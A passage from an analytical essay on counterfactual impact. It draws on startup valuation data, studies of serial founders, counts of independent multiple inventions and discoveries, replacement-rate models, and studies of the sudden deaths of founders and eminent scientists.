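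AI companies show the same pattern. Granda and colleagues state that OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance held 42% of the value of all AI unicorns at the end of March 2026. That share may be too high for that date, because the valuations they list for the three companies add up to about 37% of the $4.1 trillion total. It was about right three months later, when Granda, Rolfes and Wilkins (2026), in *Q2 2026 Global Unicorn Tracker*, valued Anthropic at $965 billion, OpenAI at $852 billion and ByteDance at $370 billion, or about 43% of a total of $5.1 trillion. PitchBook counted roughly 700 AI unicorns at the time, so these three companies made up less than 0.5% of them.

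Both the degree of concentration and the ranking of the top companies change over time. The ten most valuable unicorns of any kind held 41% of all unicorn value in 2016, 18% in 2023, and 41% again in early 2026. Anthropic was worth less than half as much as OpenAI in March 2026 but had overtaken it by the end of June. A forecaster can therefore be confident that a few companies will hold a large share of the value but still be quite unsure which ones.

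### Founders who have succeeded before

Peter Thiel argues that serial entrepreneurs would hardly exist if success were mostly luck. *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) provides data that can test this argument. The study covers 8,753 founders of 3,796 US companies that had received venture capital by 2000, including 708 serial founders, who had started more than one venture-funded company. It counts a company as successful if the company had gone public, or had filed to do so, by December 2007. About a quarter of first ventures met this standard, which is much lower than a billion-dollar valuation.

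Gompers and colleagues then estimated each group's chance of success, controlling for factors such as the company's industry, location and stage of development. Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2008) had used a sample that ran to 2003 in a working paper of the same title, but for the published article they ended the sample at 2000 to give every company enough time to succeed.

| Estimate | Previously successful | Previously failed | First-time | Odds ratio, successful to first-time |
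|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 working paper, per founder | 30% | 20% | 18% | 2.0 |
| 2010 article, per founder | 30.3% | 21.8% | 20.9% | 1.6 |
| 2010 article, per company | 30.7% | 21.3% | 17.1% | 2.1 |

Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. In the published article, the odds are 0.303/0.697, or 0.43, for a previously successful founder and 0.209/0.791, or 0.26, for a first-time founder, a ratio of 1.6. When Gompers and colleagues counted each company as one case, the odds were roughly twice as high for companies with at least one previously successful founder as for those with none. Founders who had previously failed did about as well as first-time founders, so experience alone made little difference.

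To use this result, a forecaster multiplies the starting odds by the ratio. A seed-funded startup with a 2.6% chance of becoming a unicorn has odds of 0.0267. Doubling them gives 0.0534, or a probability of 5.1%. With a ratio of 1.6, the probability is 4.1%. Both results assume that past success helps as much with reaching $1 billion as with going public, which Gompers and colleagues did not test. Doubling the 5.6% rate for the most expensive seed rounds could also count the founder's record twice, because that record may be one reason the round was expensive.

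These numbers only modestly support Thiel's argument. About 260 of the serial founders had succeeded in their first venture. If they had been no better than beginners, roughly 54 would have succeeded again in their next one, compared with about 79 at the estimated rate. Some founders would therefore succeed twice even if a first success did not predict a second. About 70% of successful founders fail to repeat their success.

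### Skill or reputation

Even the real difference between the groups may not be due to skill. *Skill vs. Luck in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital* (2006), the original version of the study, attributed a large part of success to skill. By 2010, Gompers and colleagues gave more weight to the explanation that investors, workers and customers believe a successful founder will succeed again, and make this come true by supporting the founder.

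To separate the two explanations, they divided a founder's first result into timing and management. Timing was the success rate of other companies founded in the same industry and year. For example, 52% of computer companies founded in 1983 eventually went public, but only 18% of those founded in 1985. Management was how much better or worse the founder's company did than those peers. Both predicted the outcome of the founder's next venture. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile in timing raised the expected success rate from 23.7% to 30.5%, and the same move in management raised it from 23.4% to 30.5%.

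Founders who had timed their first company well also tended to beat their peers with their next one, but founders who had beaten their peers did not time their next company any better. If good timing and good management went together in able people, each should have predicted the other. Gompers and colleagues infer that a well-timed success gives a founder a reputation, which attracts better engineers and more willing customers.

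Their evidence that timing is itself a skill is less convincing. Founders who had picked a good industry and year tended to do so again, but the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant with controls for both industry and year. About 61% of second ventures were in the same industry as the first, so someone who entered computing by chance and stayed for the internet boom would look skilled at timing. But choosing the industry and year is the skill being tested, so these controls may remove a real effect along with a spurious one.

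Reputation could also explain the results for investors. With backing from a more experienced venture firm, the predicted success rate rose from 14.3% to 20.9% for companies with first-time founders, but only from 31.6% to 32.2% for companies with previously successful founders. Founders with a strong record may attract good staff and customers without a famous investor. Or they may be so able that they don't need one, or so easy to recognise that experienced investors have no advantage in finding them. Gompers and colleagues found little sign that successful founders did better because they were rich, since these founders took outside money earlier than first-time founders did.

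Skill and reputation probably both contribute, but the study cannot show in what proportion. Reputation clearly can attract money before there is any performance to judge. Shen describes Discovery Loop, which the former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean founded in August 2026. It was reportedly seeking a valuation of $10 billion from the start, and a month later it was aiming for $50 billion. The proportion matters for counterfactual impact because money and engineers that follow a reputation would otherwise have gone to another company, which might have built much the same thing. A more direct test is what happens to a company after its founder dies.

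### Studies that include only winners

*Survivorship bias* is the error that comes from studying only successes when the failures are no longer visible. Lee's unicorn research is a good example, because her data set included only US venture-backed startups that had reached $1 billion within ten years. In a talk for STVP (2024), Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, she said that most of the founders were not 20-year-old dropouts and that the vast majority of the companies had more than one founder. She attributed the latter to how hard it is to be a solo founder.

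That may be true, but a list of winners cannot show it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 startups become unicorns, and teams founded 90 of those 100.

| Startups founded by teams, out of 10,000 | Success rate of teams | Success rate of solo founders |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1.5% | 0.25% |
| 9,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 9,500 | 0.95% | 2.0% |

The same 90 winning teams could mean that teams succeed six times as often as solo founders, equally often, or less than half as often. We can't tell which without knowing how many of the failures were teams. Lee's list can still refute the claim that successful founders must be very young, because a single older founder is enough to do so.

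The traits of successful founders also change. Ten years after Lee's first count, Fortune (2024) reported that the share of unicorn founders who had attended a top-ten university had fallen from two thirds to 20%, while the share without a technical background had risen from 10% to 40%. An investor who backed only founders who resembled the earlier ones would have turned away many of the later ones.

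Even records that seem complete can omit failures. Granda and colleagues found that only 11 of 1,587 unicorns with several funding rounds, or 0.7%, had lost value since their first recorded round. But a loss appears in the data only when a company sells shares at a lower price, which struggling companies avoid doing. By mid-2026, nearly half of all unicorns had not raised money for more than two years. EconoTimes' *Most Unicorn Exit Valuations Were Below Latest Private Financing Valuations in Third Quarter* reports that 10 of the 15 unicorns that left the private market in the third quarter of 2026 did so at valuations below those of their latest private financing. Carta's unicorn rates can also hide later losses, because they use the highest valuation a startup ever reached. Fortune (2021) cites research by the investor Ali Tamaseb in which 17% of unicorns turned out to be overvalued or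 to have an unviable business.

### Picking winners in advance

Forecasters can beat the base rate, but not by enough to identify the winner. In *VCBench*, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models 9,000 anonymised founder profiles and asked which founders would succeed. On average in the market, 1.9% of companies picked at founding succeed. DeepSeek-V3's picks succeeded more than six times as often, and most of the models beat the human benchmarks. Even at six times the market average, or about 11%, almost nine out of ten picks would fail. The models may have recognised a few famous founders, although the anonymisation cut that risk by more than 90%.

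Human experts seem to be better at rejecting poor ideas than at ranking good ones. A reader of Daniel and Todd's essay described a Canadian programme that rated inventions for a small fee. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55% succeeded commercially, compared with none of those with the lowest. Another reader noted that the programme could distinguish roughly the top 2% from the rest but could not distinguish much among the next 18%. Commercial success is also far more common than transforming an industry. Scott, Shu and Lubynsky also studied commercial viability, and found that experts could collectively predict it without specialist knowledge of the industry or the science.

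Success is much harder to predict among companies that have already passed a strict selection. Kerr and colleagues found that one successful venture firm's initial scores for its investments were unrelated to how they turned out. Todd suggested in the discussion of the essay that success within the top 1% to 5% of startups is mostly luck, and that useful predictors exist mainly for startups in general. This fits the skill-plus-luck model, in which selection leaves candidates of similar ability. Science may be more predictable, since Daniel and Todd found that past citations predict future citations and prizes. Their review nevertheless made them a little less confident that a few people can be expected in advance to far outperform everyone else.

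### Private gain and technological effect

A valuation estimates what a company's future profits are worth to its owners. It can be very high because the company dominates a market that a rival would otherwise have dominated. A company that changed a technology can still have a low valuation if others were free to copy the change, as they copied Whitney's cotton gin. A high valuation also doesn't necessarily indicate a strong business. When PitchBook scored 18 of the largest private companies on qualities such as revenue and the durability of their advantages, the two most valuable, Anthropic and OpenAI, ranked 11th and 15th.

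The unicorn rate is therefore a poor estimate of the rate of outsized impact, and it could be too high or too low. Few of the 1,743 unicorns that PitchBook counted in mid-2026 can have changed how a whole economy works, which suggests that the true rate among funded startups is much lower. But some people who change a technology work in universities, government laboratories or large established firms and never start a company, so they don't appear in these records.

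## How often inventions have more than one inventor

*Multiples* are discoveries and inventions that two or more people or teams made independently. They are better evidence of who else would have done what a successful company did than company valuations, which mainly show who succeeded. Gilfillan's view that individual inventors are dispensable rests partly on how common multiples are.

Researchers have spent a century counting discoveries and inventions that more than one person made independently. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 in 1922, and Robert K. Merton had about 260 by 1961. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton eventually collected 1,434, which took a decade of searching by hand, according to *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025). The idea that discoveries often have more than one discoverer is much older than these lists. *Resistance to the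 Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) names Macaulay, Engels and Einstein among the many people who had independently noticed the pattern.

Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery* that these lists prove only that several people can have the same idea. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody drew them from a complete survey of ideas. They are also vague about what makes two ideas the same, and critics attacked Ogburn and Thomas on this point, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*. In that article, the management scholar Michaël Bikard describes his own research, in which software found 10,927 pairs of scientific papers that later authors habitually cite side by side, as if for one discovery. But a pair could enter his list only if other authors had cited both papers often enough, so his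 list does not give a rate either.

Merton nevertheless hypothesized in 1961 that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", even those that seem to have a single author, as quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on his work. Two years later he was more careful, writing that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions. Nobody had properly identified these conditions, because historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed. He warned that if a funder cut the number of teams on a problem to save money, the solution might stop being inevitable, at least for a while.

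### A census of major inventions

Estimating the rate of multiple invention requires a list of inventions compiled without regard to how many inventors each had. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention*, Brian Potter (2025) used the roughly 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 in Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. For each one, he looked for three kinds of parallel effort.

In the weakest kind of multiple invention, someone else had described the same basic idea, with a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. When Bell Labs went to patent the transistor in 1948, the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had already patented a similar device in 1926, although he almost certainly could not have built one with the materials of his day. In the next kind, someone else had seriously tried to make the invention. Wilhelm Ostwald tried to synthesise ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts, which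 was the right approach, but only Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded. In the strongest kind, the parallel effort worked or nearly worked, as with the integrated circuits that Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce each patented in 1959.

Of the 190 inventions, 105 (55%) had a parallel effort of some kind, and 72 (38%) had a parallel success or near-success. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than thirty attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. The rate of parallel invention changed little between 1800 and 1970. It was similar for electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions, though the groups were too small to reveal modest differences.

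Lemley claims that two or more teams invent almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time. Potter's rates are high, but well below that. Potter found no parallel effort for 85 of the 190 inventions.

The hardest part of the work was judging whether inventors had worked independently. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, which makes it durable, but Hancock apparently started only after obtaining a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked backwards from it. Peter Durand seems simply to have patented in England the method of preserving food that Nicolas Appert had developed, so neither pair is a true multiple. Other cases are unclear. Werner von Siemens had access to a publication that featured Fyodor Pirotsky's work on electric trams, but there is no evidence that he used it. Potter left out efforts that looked purely derivative, and he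 generally accepted historians' judgment when they called two efforts independent. That probably makes his count somewhat too high, though failed attempts that left no record push it in the other direction.

38% is a better starting point than 55% for forecasting how much later a technology would have arrived without its inventor. A working rival device is good evidence that the invention would have arrived soon anyway. Lilienfeld's patent shows that the idea of a transistor could occur to someone else, but the patent didn't lead to a transistor.

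### Ordinary discoveries

The rates for everyday research are far lower. Clancy begins with a 1966 survey in which Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 scientists whether anyone had ever published their results before them. Of these, 63% said it had happened at least once, but only 1.2% said it had already happened with their current project. If scientists are on average halfway through a project, the chance of it happening at some point during a whole project is about 2.5%. The two answers are consistent, because a scientist with a 2.5% risk on each project would have a 63% chance of it happening at least once in about 39 projects.

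Structural biology provides a more exact count. Researchers in this field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit each finished model in the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it confidential until publication. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could therefore see when two teams had been working on the same or a very similar protein before either had published. This happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017.

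Patents seem to give a much lower figure, though it is surely too low as a measure of how often people have the same idea. Until 2013, US law awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, not the first to apply, so the Patent Office held a special proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. There were 1,329 decisions in such cases from 1998 to 2014, against about 6.3 million successful applications, or 0.02%. This counts only rivals who both applied, and an inventor who learns of a competitor's patent has little reason to apply. The incentives also differ from those in science. As INSEAD Knowledge notes, several teams can share the credit for a discovery, but only one can get a patent.

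Clancy also made a rougher estimate of how often people later reinvent patented things. About 14% of a large sample of US patents were used to reject a later application because its invention was not new. He calculates that at most 57% of these rejections caused the application to fail, which gives 0.14 × 0.57, or about 8% over a decade. The true figure could be lower, because some applicants may have adapted a patent they had read, or higher, because some people who would have reinvented a device may have found the patent first and stopped.

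| Type of work | Period | Share with an independent duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' research projects | 1966 | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures | 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| US patent applications, at nearly the same time | 1998–2014 | 0.02% |
| US patents, over the following decade | issued 1999–2007 | up to about 8% |
| Major inventions, counting successes and near-successes | 1800–1970 | 38% |

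### Why important problems attract rivals

Clancy and Potter explain most of this gap in the same way. People can often see in advance that a problem is important, so many work on it. Rusting steel and lamps that set off mine explosions were expensive or deadly problems, and everyone who wanted to solve them had to use the same materials and knowledge.

Hill and Stein tested this idea directly. They predicted how many citations a paper on each protein would receive, using only facts available before the work began, such as whether the protein occurs in humans. Proteins with higher predictions attracted more teams, and the most popular group of proteins received almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. Papers on proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Hagstrom's survey also supports the idea, since scientists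 with more citations were more likely to have lost a race at some point, even after he allowed for how much they had published.

The difference between 2.9% and 38% probably exaggerates how much more competition important problems attract. The protein count covers only the short time before a result becomes public, while Potter's census includes pairs that are years or decades apart. With a 3% chance of duplication each year, 46% of discoveries would have a duplicate within twenty years, even if none were especially important. The census also uses broader categories. It lists Charles Parsons's steam turbine of 1884 as a multiple because Gustaf de Laval had invented a different type in 1882, whereas two protein models must describe nearly the same molecule to count as duplicates.

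### Calculating the replacement rate

These rates can be turned into an estimate of how long the world would have waited without a particular discoverer. Let r be the replacement rate. The chance that nobody else makes the discovery in the first year is 1 − r. If r stays the same, the chance that nobody does so in n years is

(1 − r)ⁿ

and the expected wait is about 1/r years.

| Yearly replacement rate | Chance that nobody succeeds in 20 years | Expected wait | Time until the chance of success reaches one half |
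|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 85% | 125 years | 86 years |
| 2% | 67% | 50 years | 34 years |
| 3% | 54% | 33 years | 23 years |
| 10% | 12% | 10 years | 7 years |

The first row uses the patent estimate of 8% a decade. The next two use the rates for scientific papers, assuming a project takes one year. Clancy calculates that if it takes two, the chance that nobody succeeds in twenty years rises to between 74% and 82%. His 10% rate for an important discovery is illustrative rather than measured. He concludes that most papers and patents would probably still be missing two decades after being erased from history, but that the most important ideas have many potential discoverers.

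The formula also shows what each additional rival contributes. If m teams each have an independent yearly chance p, the combined rate is

r = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

Five teams that each have a 2% chance of making an invention in a given year have a combined yearly chance of 9.6%. If a funder closes four of them to avoid duplication, the chance falls to 2% and the expected wait grows from about ten years to fifty. Merton described this danger. He also argued that a scientific genius is equivalent to a considerable number of less talented scientists. For example, a genius with a yearly chance of nearly 10% could do the work of the five teams, and the field could replace that person only with several others.

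Forecasters rarely know the replacement rate, and using an average rate can make them badly underestimate the wait. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 2% or 10% a year. The expected wait is then 30 years, the average of 50 and 10. Averaging the rates first gives 6% and a wait of only 17 years. It also understates the chance that nobody succeeds within twenty years, giving 29% instead of 39%.

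The least realistic assumption is that the rate stays constant. It could rise as new instruments and results make the discovery easier, or fall as researchers move on to other subjects, as happened to some extent in scientific communities that war had separated. Researchers can seldom measure the rate afterward, because people who might have made the discovery independently stop trying once it is public.

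### How many inventors had a duplicate

The share of inventions that are multiples is lower than the share of inventors who had a duplicate, because each multiple has at least two inventors. The usual model for the difference is the Poisson distribution, which describes how often an event happens when many people each have a small, independent chance of causing it. *busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, applies this model to mathematical proofs. The post assumes researchers work in isolation, which was more realistic before e-mail and good international telephone lines.

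Let λ be the average number of independent makers per possible invention. The chance of no maker is e^(−λ), and the chance of exactly one is λe^(−λ). History records only the inventions that somebody made, so the share of those with a single maker is

λ / (e^λ − 1)

If 38% of inventions are multiples, this share is 62%, and λ comes to about 0.89. For 1,000 equally promising inventions, the model then gives:

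| Independent makers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inventions | 411 | 365 | 163 | 48 | 13 |

In the model, 589 of the 1,000 inventions get made, and 224 of those (38%) have more than one inventor. Of the 890 inventors, 365 are the only one to make their invention, and the other 525 (59%) make something that at least one other inventor also makes. If the model holds, an estimate of the chance that a particular inventor was replaceable should therefore start nearer to 59% than 38%.

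The same model implies that 411 of the possible inventions are never made. That number is an extrapolation, since historians can't count inventions that don't exist, but it shows that multiples can be common even when many inventions are missed. So even if most inventors have a duplicate, not every invention has to be inevitable.

In the model, every possible invention also attracts the same interest. If instead 100 popular ideas had an average of 2 makers each and 900 obscure ones had an average of 0.1, about 37% of the resulting inventions would be multiples, almost the same as before. But the maker of a popular invention would have an 86% chance of having a duplicate, compared with about 10% for the maker of an obscure one, so a forecast based on the overall average would be far off for either.

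### Breakthroughs in citation data

Li and colleagues looked for multiples in a database of some 40 million journal articles. They used the disruption index, which measures how far a paper replaces the earlier work it cites:

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Here Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 means that later authors cite the new paper but not the work it was based on.

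Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, and treated those with the same most-cited reference as versions of one breakthrough. The group sizes had a long tail, whereas the Poisson model predicts that large groups are extremely rare. Merton's list, Simonton's list and the Protein Data Bank also had long tails. Li and colleagues accept that this contradicts the mathematics usually associated with Merton, but they think it supports his main claim that discoveries are inevitable.

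The long tail is believable because it appears in four quite different collections. We should also expect one if some problems attract many researchers and others almost none. Under that explanation, only the popular discoveries seem likely to happen without any one team. But researchers may also influence one another, with one team's progress drawing others to the problem. One of the study's figures has a heading stating that multiple discoveries "are not independent". If one team's progress does draw in others, removing the first team might also remove some of the rest, which would make the discovery less inevitable.

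The groups may also not be real multiples, because two papers can replace the same classic work with different discoveries, and the rule requires a shared reference, not a shared date. To show that replacement happens within one research problem, Li and colleagues report that 62% of highly disruptive papers shared a field with their most-cited reference, compared with 1.5% of random pairs. However, scientists mostly cite work from their own field, so random pairs are a very low baseline. The fields are also broad, such as molecular biology, so sharing one is weak evidence that two papers made the same discovery.

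Some of Li and colleagues' case studies are stronger examples of independent invention than others. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing reached equivalent results about the limits of computation by different routes in 1936 and 1937. The structure of DNA is a weaker example. Li and colleagues say that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed the double helix independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, but Watson and Crick acknowledged in their paper that they knew the general nature of Franklin's unpublished results.

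*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that the index can also miss true multiples. Suppose 80 later papers cite only a breakthrough paper, 10 cite both it and its references, and 30 cite only the references. The breakthrough's score is 70/120, or 0.58. If the breakthrough also cites a rival paper with the same discovery, and all 90 papers that cite the breakthrough cite the rival too, the score falls to −90/120, or −0.75, because the rival counts as one of the breakthrough's references.

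Citations between parallel papers have lowered the scores of real discoveries. In November 1974 two teams announced the same new particle, the J/ψ meson, and their papers, published in the same journal issue, cited each other. One of the papers scored −0.64 but would have scored 0.80 without the mutual citations. Peter Higgs's 1964 paper on why particles have mass scored −0.27 instead of 0.28 because it cited a parallel paper by François Englert and Robert Brout. A threshold of 0.2 excludes both papers. It also excludes "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, which scored 0.03 although scientists surveyed by Li and colleagues placed it among the ten leading breakthroughs.

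Kim and colleagues built an alternative method that compares how later research as a whole uses two papers. In physics, it produced 18,417 pairs of possible simultaneous discoveries. The researchers read the 80 papers in those pairs with more than 300 citations and judged that 64 reported simultaneous discoveries. But in 30 of the 64, the same authors had spread one finding over several papers, so only 34 of the 80 reported a discovery that another team had made independently. Citation data can therefore help identify possible multiple discoveries, but someone still has to read the papers to establish that the discoveries were independent.

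Even Li and colleagues write that funding, infrastructure and collaboration influence how and when breakthroughs happen, and that science might have developed around Church's framework instead of Turing's. An actor could therefore still greatly affect the timing and form of a discovery that was bound to happen eventually.

### Discoveries without a known duplicate

A *singleton* is a discovery or invention for which nobody has found an independent second maker. Merton thought that most singletons were forestalled multiples, meaning that someone else would have made the discovery if the first person had not. He argued that scientists worry so much about being first because they know that others are close behind, which the historian John Hedley Brooke considers among the more plausible of Merton's arguments. Hagstrom's survey suggests that this fear is reasonable. Yet if every singleton counts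 as a forestalled multiple, no historical record could count against the theory. A better approach is to look for cases in which rivals had a real chance to repeat the discovery, and see how long they took.

Some discoveries are made again after the first work goes unpublished or unnoticed. *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes how other scientists repeated many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries because he had left them unpublished. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866 to little effect, and several botanists arrived at them independently around 1900. For more than thirty years Mendel's work would have passed for a singleton, and then it had several duplicates. A replacement rate that was low for a generation and then rose steeply fits this history better than a constant rate. The history also illustrates Merton's point that a discovery has to be noticed as well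 as made, so later discoverers are still useful if the first one was ignored.

Another test is how long an invention had been feasible before anyone made it. René Laennec made the first stethoscope in 1816 by rolling up a sheet of paper. Doctors had been putting their ears to patients' chests since antiquity, and any of them with paper could have made one. Since none did for centuries, the replacement rate must have been very low. Isolated societies offer a similar comparison. Greek philosophers had concluded by the fourth century BC that the Earth is a sphere, but most Chinese scholars still thought it was flat when Jesuit missionaries arrived nearly two thousand years later.

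A rival inventor may have depended on the original inventor's work. Goodyear's vulcanised rubber looks more like a singleton given that Hancock drew on it. General relativity is another plausible candidate, since David Hilbert came close to its equations in 1915 but was building on Einstein's unfinished work. Special relativity is a poor candidate because Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had much of the mathematics before Einstein's 1905 paper.

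According to Lemley, true singletons often result from an accident or an experimental error rather than a deliberate attempt to invent. This is plausible, because people who reason from the same knowledge towards the same goal tend to arrive at the same invention, while few are likely to have the same accident. It also makes singletons especially hard to predict from an inventor's plans.

The longest waits may be for ideas whose importance becomes clear only later. Clancy considers these the most fragile part of progress, because few people work on them, and if one gives up, there may be nobody to take over. Green fluorescent protein is a likely example. Biologists isolated it from a jellyfish in the early 1960s while studying how the animal glows, and decades later it became a standard tool for seeing proteins inside living cells. In the meantime, hardly anyone had a practical reason to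 study jellyfish light.

Potter is less worried, because the overall rate of multiples on his list is high even though the list includes both inventions that people needed at the time, such as the miners' safety lamp, and discoveries whose value emerged later, such as electrical induction. He admits that this is weak evidence, because he did not calculate separate rates for the two groups. The list also includes only things that somebody made or discovered and that turned out to matter, so it leaves out ideas that nobody has discovered yet.

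If two discoveries are worth the same amount each year, but one has a replacement rate of 10% and the other 2%, the discoverer with the 2% rate has five times the expected counterfactual impact. At the time, though, the discoverer with the 10% rate will probably look more important, with more rivals, funding and attention.

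## What happens when a key person dies or is cut off

Multiples are only indirect evidence of how replaceable someone is. An unexpected death is a more direct test, since it removes one person and leaves others free to take over the work.

Most departures are poor evidence of a person's impact, because they are usually related to how the work was going. Investors dismiss founders whose companies are struggling, and voters are more likely to reject a president in a recession. If a company does badly after its founder leaves, the trouble may have caused the departure rather than the other way round. The timing of a fatal heart attack or plane crash, however, has little to do with sales or economic growth. Such a death is therefore a *natural experiment*, an event outside the researcher's control that changes one factor almost at random.

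Researchers still need an estimate of what would have happened if the person had lived. They usually get it by finding a similar case in which nobody died and comparing the changes:

effect = change where the person died − change in the matched case

Suppose two startups each sell $1 million worth of goods a year. The founder of one dies, and three years later that firm sells $500,000 worth while the other sells $1.2 million. Comparing the firm's sales before and after the death puts the loss at $500,000. Comparing the change in its sales with the change at the other firm puts the loss at $700,000, which includes the growth it missed. The second method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two firms' sales would otherwise have changed alike. Researchers can't verify that directly, but they can check whether their sales were changing alike before the death.

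### Founders and early employees

*Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (Becker and Hvide, 2022) applied this approach to the deaths of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs. According to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, the study covered 73,000 Norwegian firms founded between 1999 and 2015 and counted anyone who initially owned at least 10% of a firm as an entrepreneur. In larger startups, a death reduced sales by about 60% on average. Small startups suffered mainly by going out of business. A death also lowered a startup's chance of being in the top tenth by sales or employment by about 2.5 percentage points, a quarter of the average firm's chance.

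An earlier draft, *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2015), explains the method in more detail. It paired 205 firms whose majority owner died with firms that started in the same year and had similar founders. The paired firms performed alike until the year before the death. Becker and Hvide expected the firms that lost their owner to dip and then recover, but saw no sign of recovery after four or five years. These firms were also twice as likely to go bankrupt, so the losses were not just due to heirs closing businesses they didn't want. The effects were weaker in firms more than seven years old when the founder died.

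Any sudden change of leader can harm a young firm, even if the successor is just as able. To account for this, Becker and Hvide compared the deaths of chief executives who had founded their firm with the deaths of those who had not, and found that the founders' deaths did much more damage. Monash Business School adds that the effect was smaller when the entrepreneur had provided money but did not work in the firm. Both results suggest that founders' work contributes something a hired manager can't easily replace. The comparison isn't perfect, because a firm that has already hired an outside chief executive may be better organised to survive losing one.

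The repeat success of some founders doesn't show whether founders matter or investors merely believe they do. These deaths are better evidence that founders matter, because the firms' customers bought less afterward. But a death removes a founder's reputation and contacts along with their skill, so it cannot show which of these the firm was missing.

The 60% figure applies to small companies. According to the University of Warwick, startups in an early version of the study averaged two employees in their first year, and the largest had about 20. In the 2015 draft, the largest fifth of firms, those with more than about eight employees, showed no detectable effect, perhaps because they differed so much from one another. The published study deserves more weight because it covered many more deaths, and it did find a large effect in larger startups. Neither version justifies applying the figure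 to a company with thousands of employees.

In older or better-funded companies, losing a founder can even help. Becker and Hvide cite a 1985 study of 53 publicly traded US companies. It found that share prices fell on average when a senior manager died but rose when a founder who was still chief executive died. Investors may have thought these founders had stayed too long.

*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2018) reached a similar conclusion about US startups with venture capital. Startups that replaced their founders did worse than others, but investors may replace founders mainly when a company is already in trouble. Ewens and Marx therefore used changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete agreements, which restrict people from leaving to work for a competitor. These changes made outside executives easier or harder to hire for reasons unrelated to any particular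 startup. Using them, Ewens and Marx estimated that replacing a founder improved performance. This doesn't contradict the Norwegian results. Founders die whether or not they are doing well, often with no successor ready, whereas investors can choose which founder to replace, when, and with whom.

Ordinary early employees can be hard to replace too. Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023), in *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, studied about 25,000 US startups where a member of the first-year team died prematurely. For most firms, they defined founders as people who were there from the start and were among the three best paid. Early joiners were everyone else who worked there in the first year. Their example of an early joiner is Marissa Mayer, who joined Google in 1999 as a junior programmer and went on to shape its search page.

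The death of an early joiner reduced both employment and revenue by roughly 6%, and the gap remained ten years later. When someone hired in the second year died, the firm recovered within two to three years. A founder's death did more harm, mainly because it made the firm more likely to close soon afterward. Choi and colleagues attribute the lasting losses to routines and unwritten knowledge that members of the first team develop and keep in their heads. If they are right, how hard a person is to replace depends partly on when they joined, not only on unusual talent.

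None of these studies tracked where the customers went. If a restaurant loses 60% of its sales after its owner dies, most of the diners it lost probably eat somewhere else. The owner was vital to the restaurant, but people in the town may still eat out nearly as often as before.

### Eminent scientists

Effects outside the organisation are easier to see in science, because researchers can count the papers that everyone else publishes on the same subject. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) began with 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5% of the profession. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. At least 185 died suddenly, and 229 after a long illness.

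Azoulay and colleagues defined each scientist's subfields using the papers that the scientist's laboratory published in the last five years of the scientist's life. For each paper, they used an algorithm that finds articles on similar topics without using citation or collaboration data. For example, it found 72 related articles for a 1998 paper on yeast spores from the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003. They compared 3,076 such subfields with 31,142 subfields of living scientists matched by age and by the journal, year and citations of their papers.

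After the death, papers by the scientist's former co-authors fell by 20.7% compared with the matched subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so the field as a whole did not shrink:

| Papers by | Share before the death | Change | Effect on the subfield's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former co-authors | 11% | −20.7% | −2.3% |
| Everyone else | 89% | +8.6% | +7.7% |
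| Both groups | 100% | | +5.4% |

Azoulay and colleagues directly estimated that the total number of papers in the subfield rose by 5.2%, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true change could be zero. Most of the new papers came from people who had hardly worked in the subfield before, not from the dead scientist's established competitors. The increase was largest among the most highly cited papers, and the number of little-cited papers fell slightly. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics, but they drew on more recent research and mostly did not cite the dead scientist.

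Most of the new entry was into fields that had lost an especially eminent scientist. Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. That is plausible, though this part of the analysis shows only a correlation. The 452 scientists probably did not obstruct outsiders deliberately, since in their last five years only three of them had sat on the panels that review federal grant applications, and only three had edited journals.

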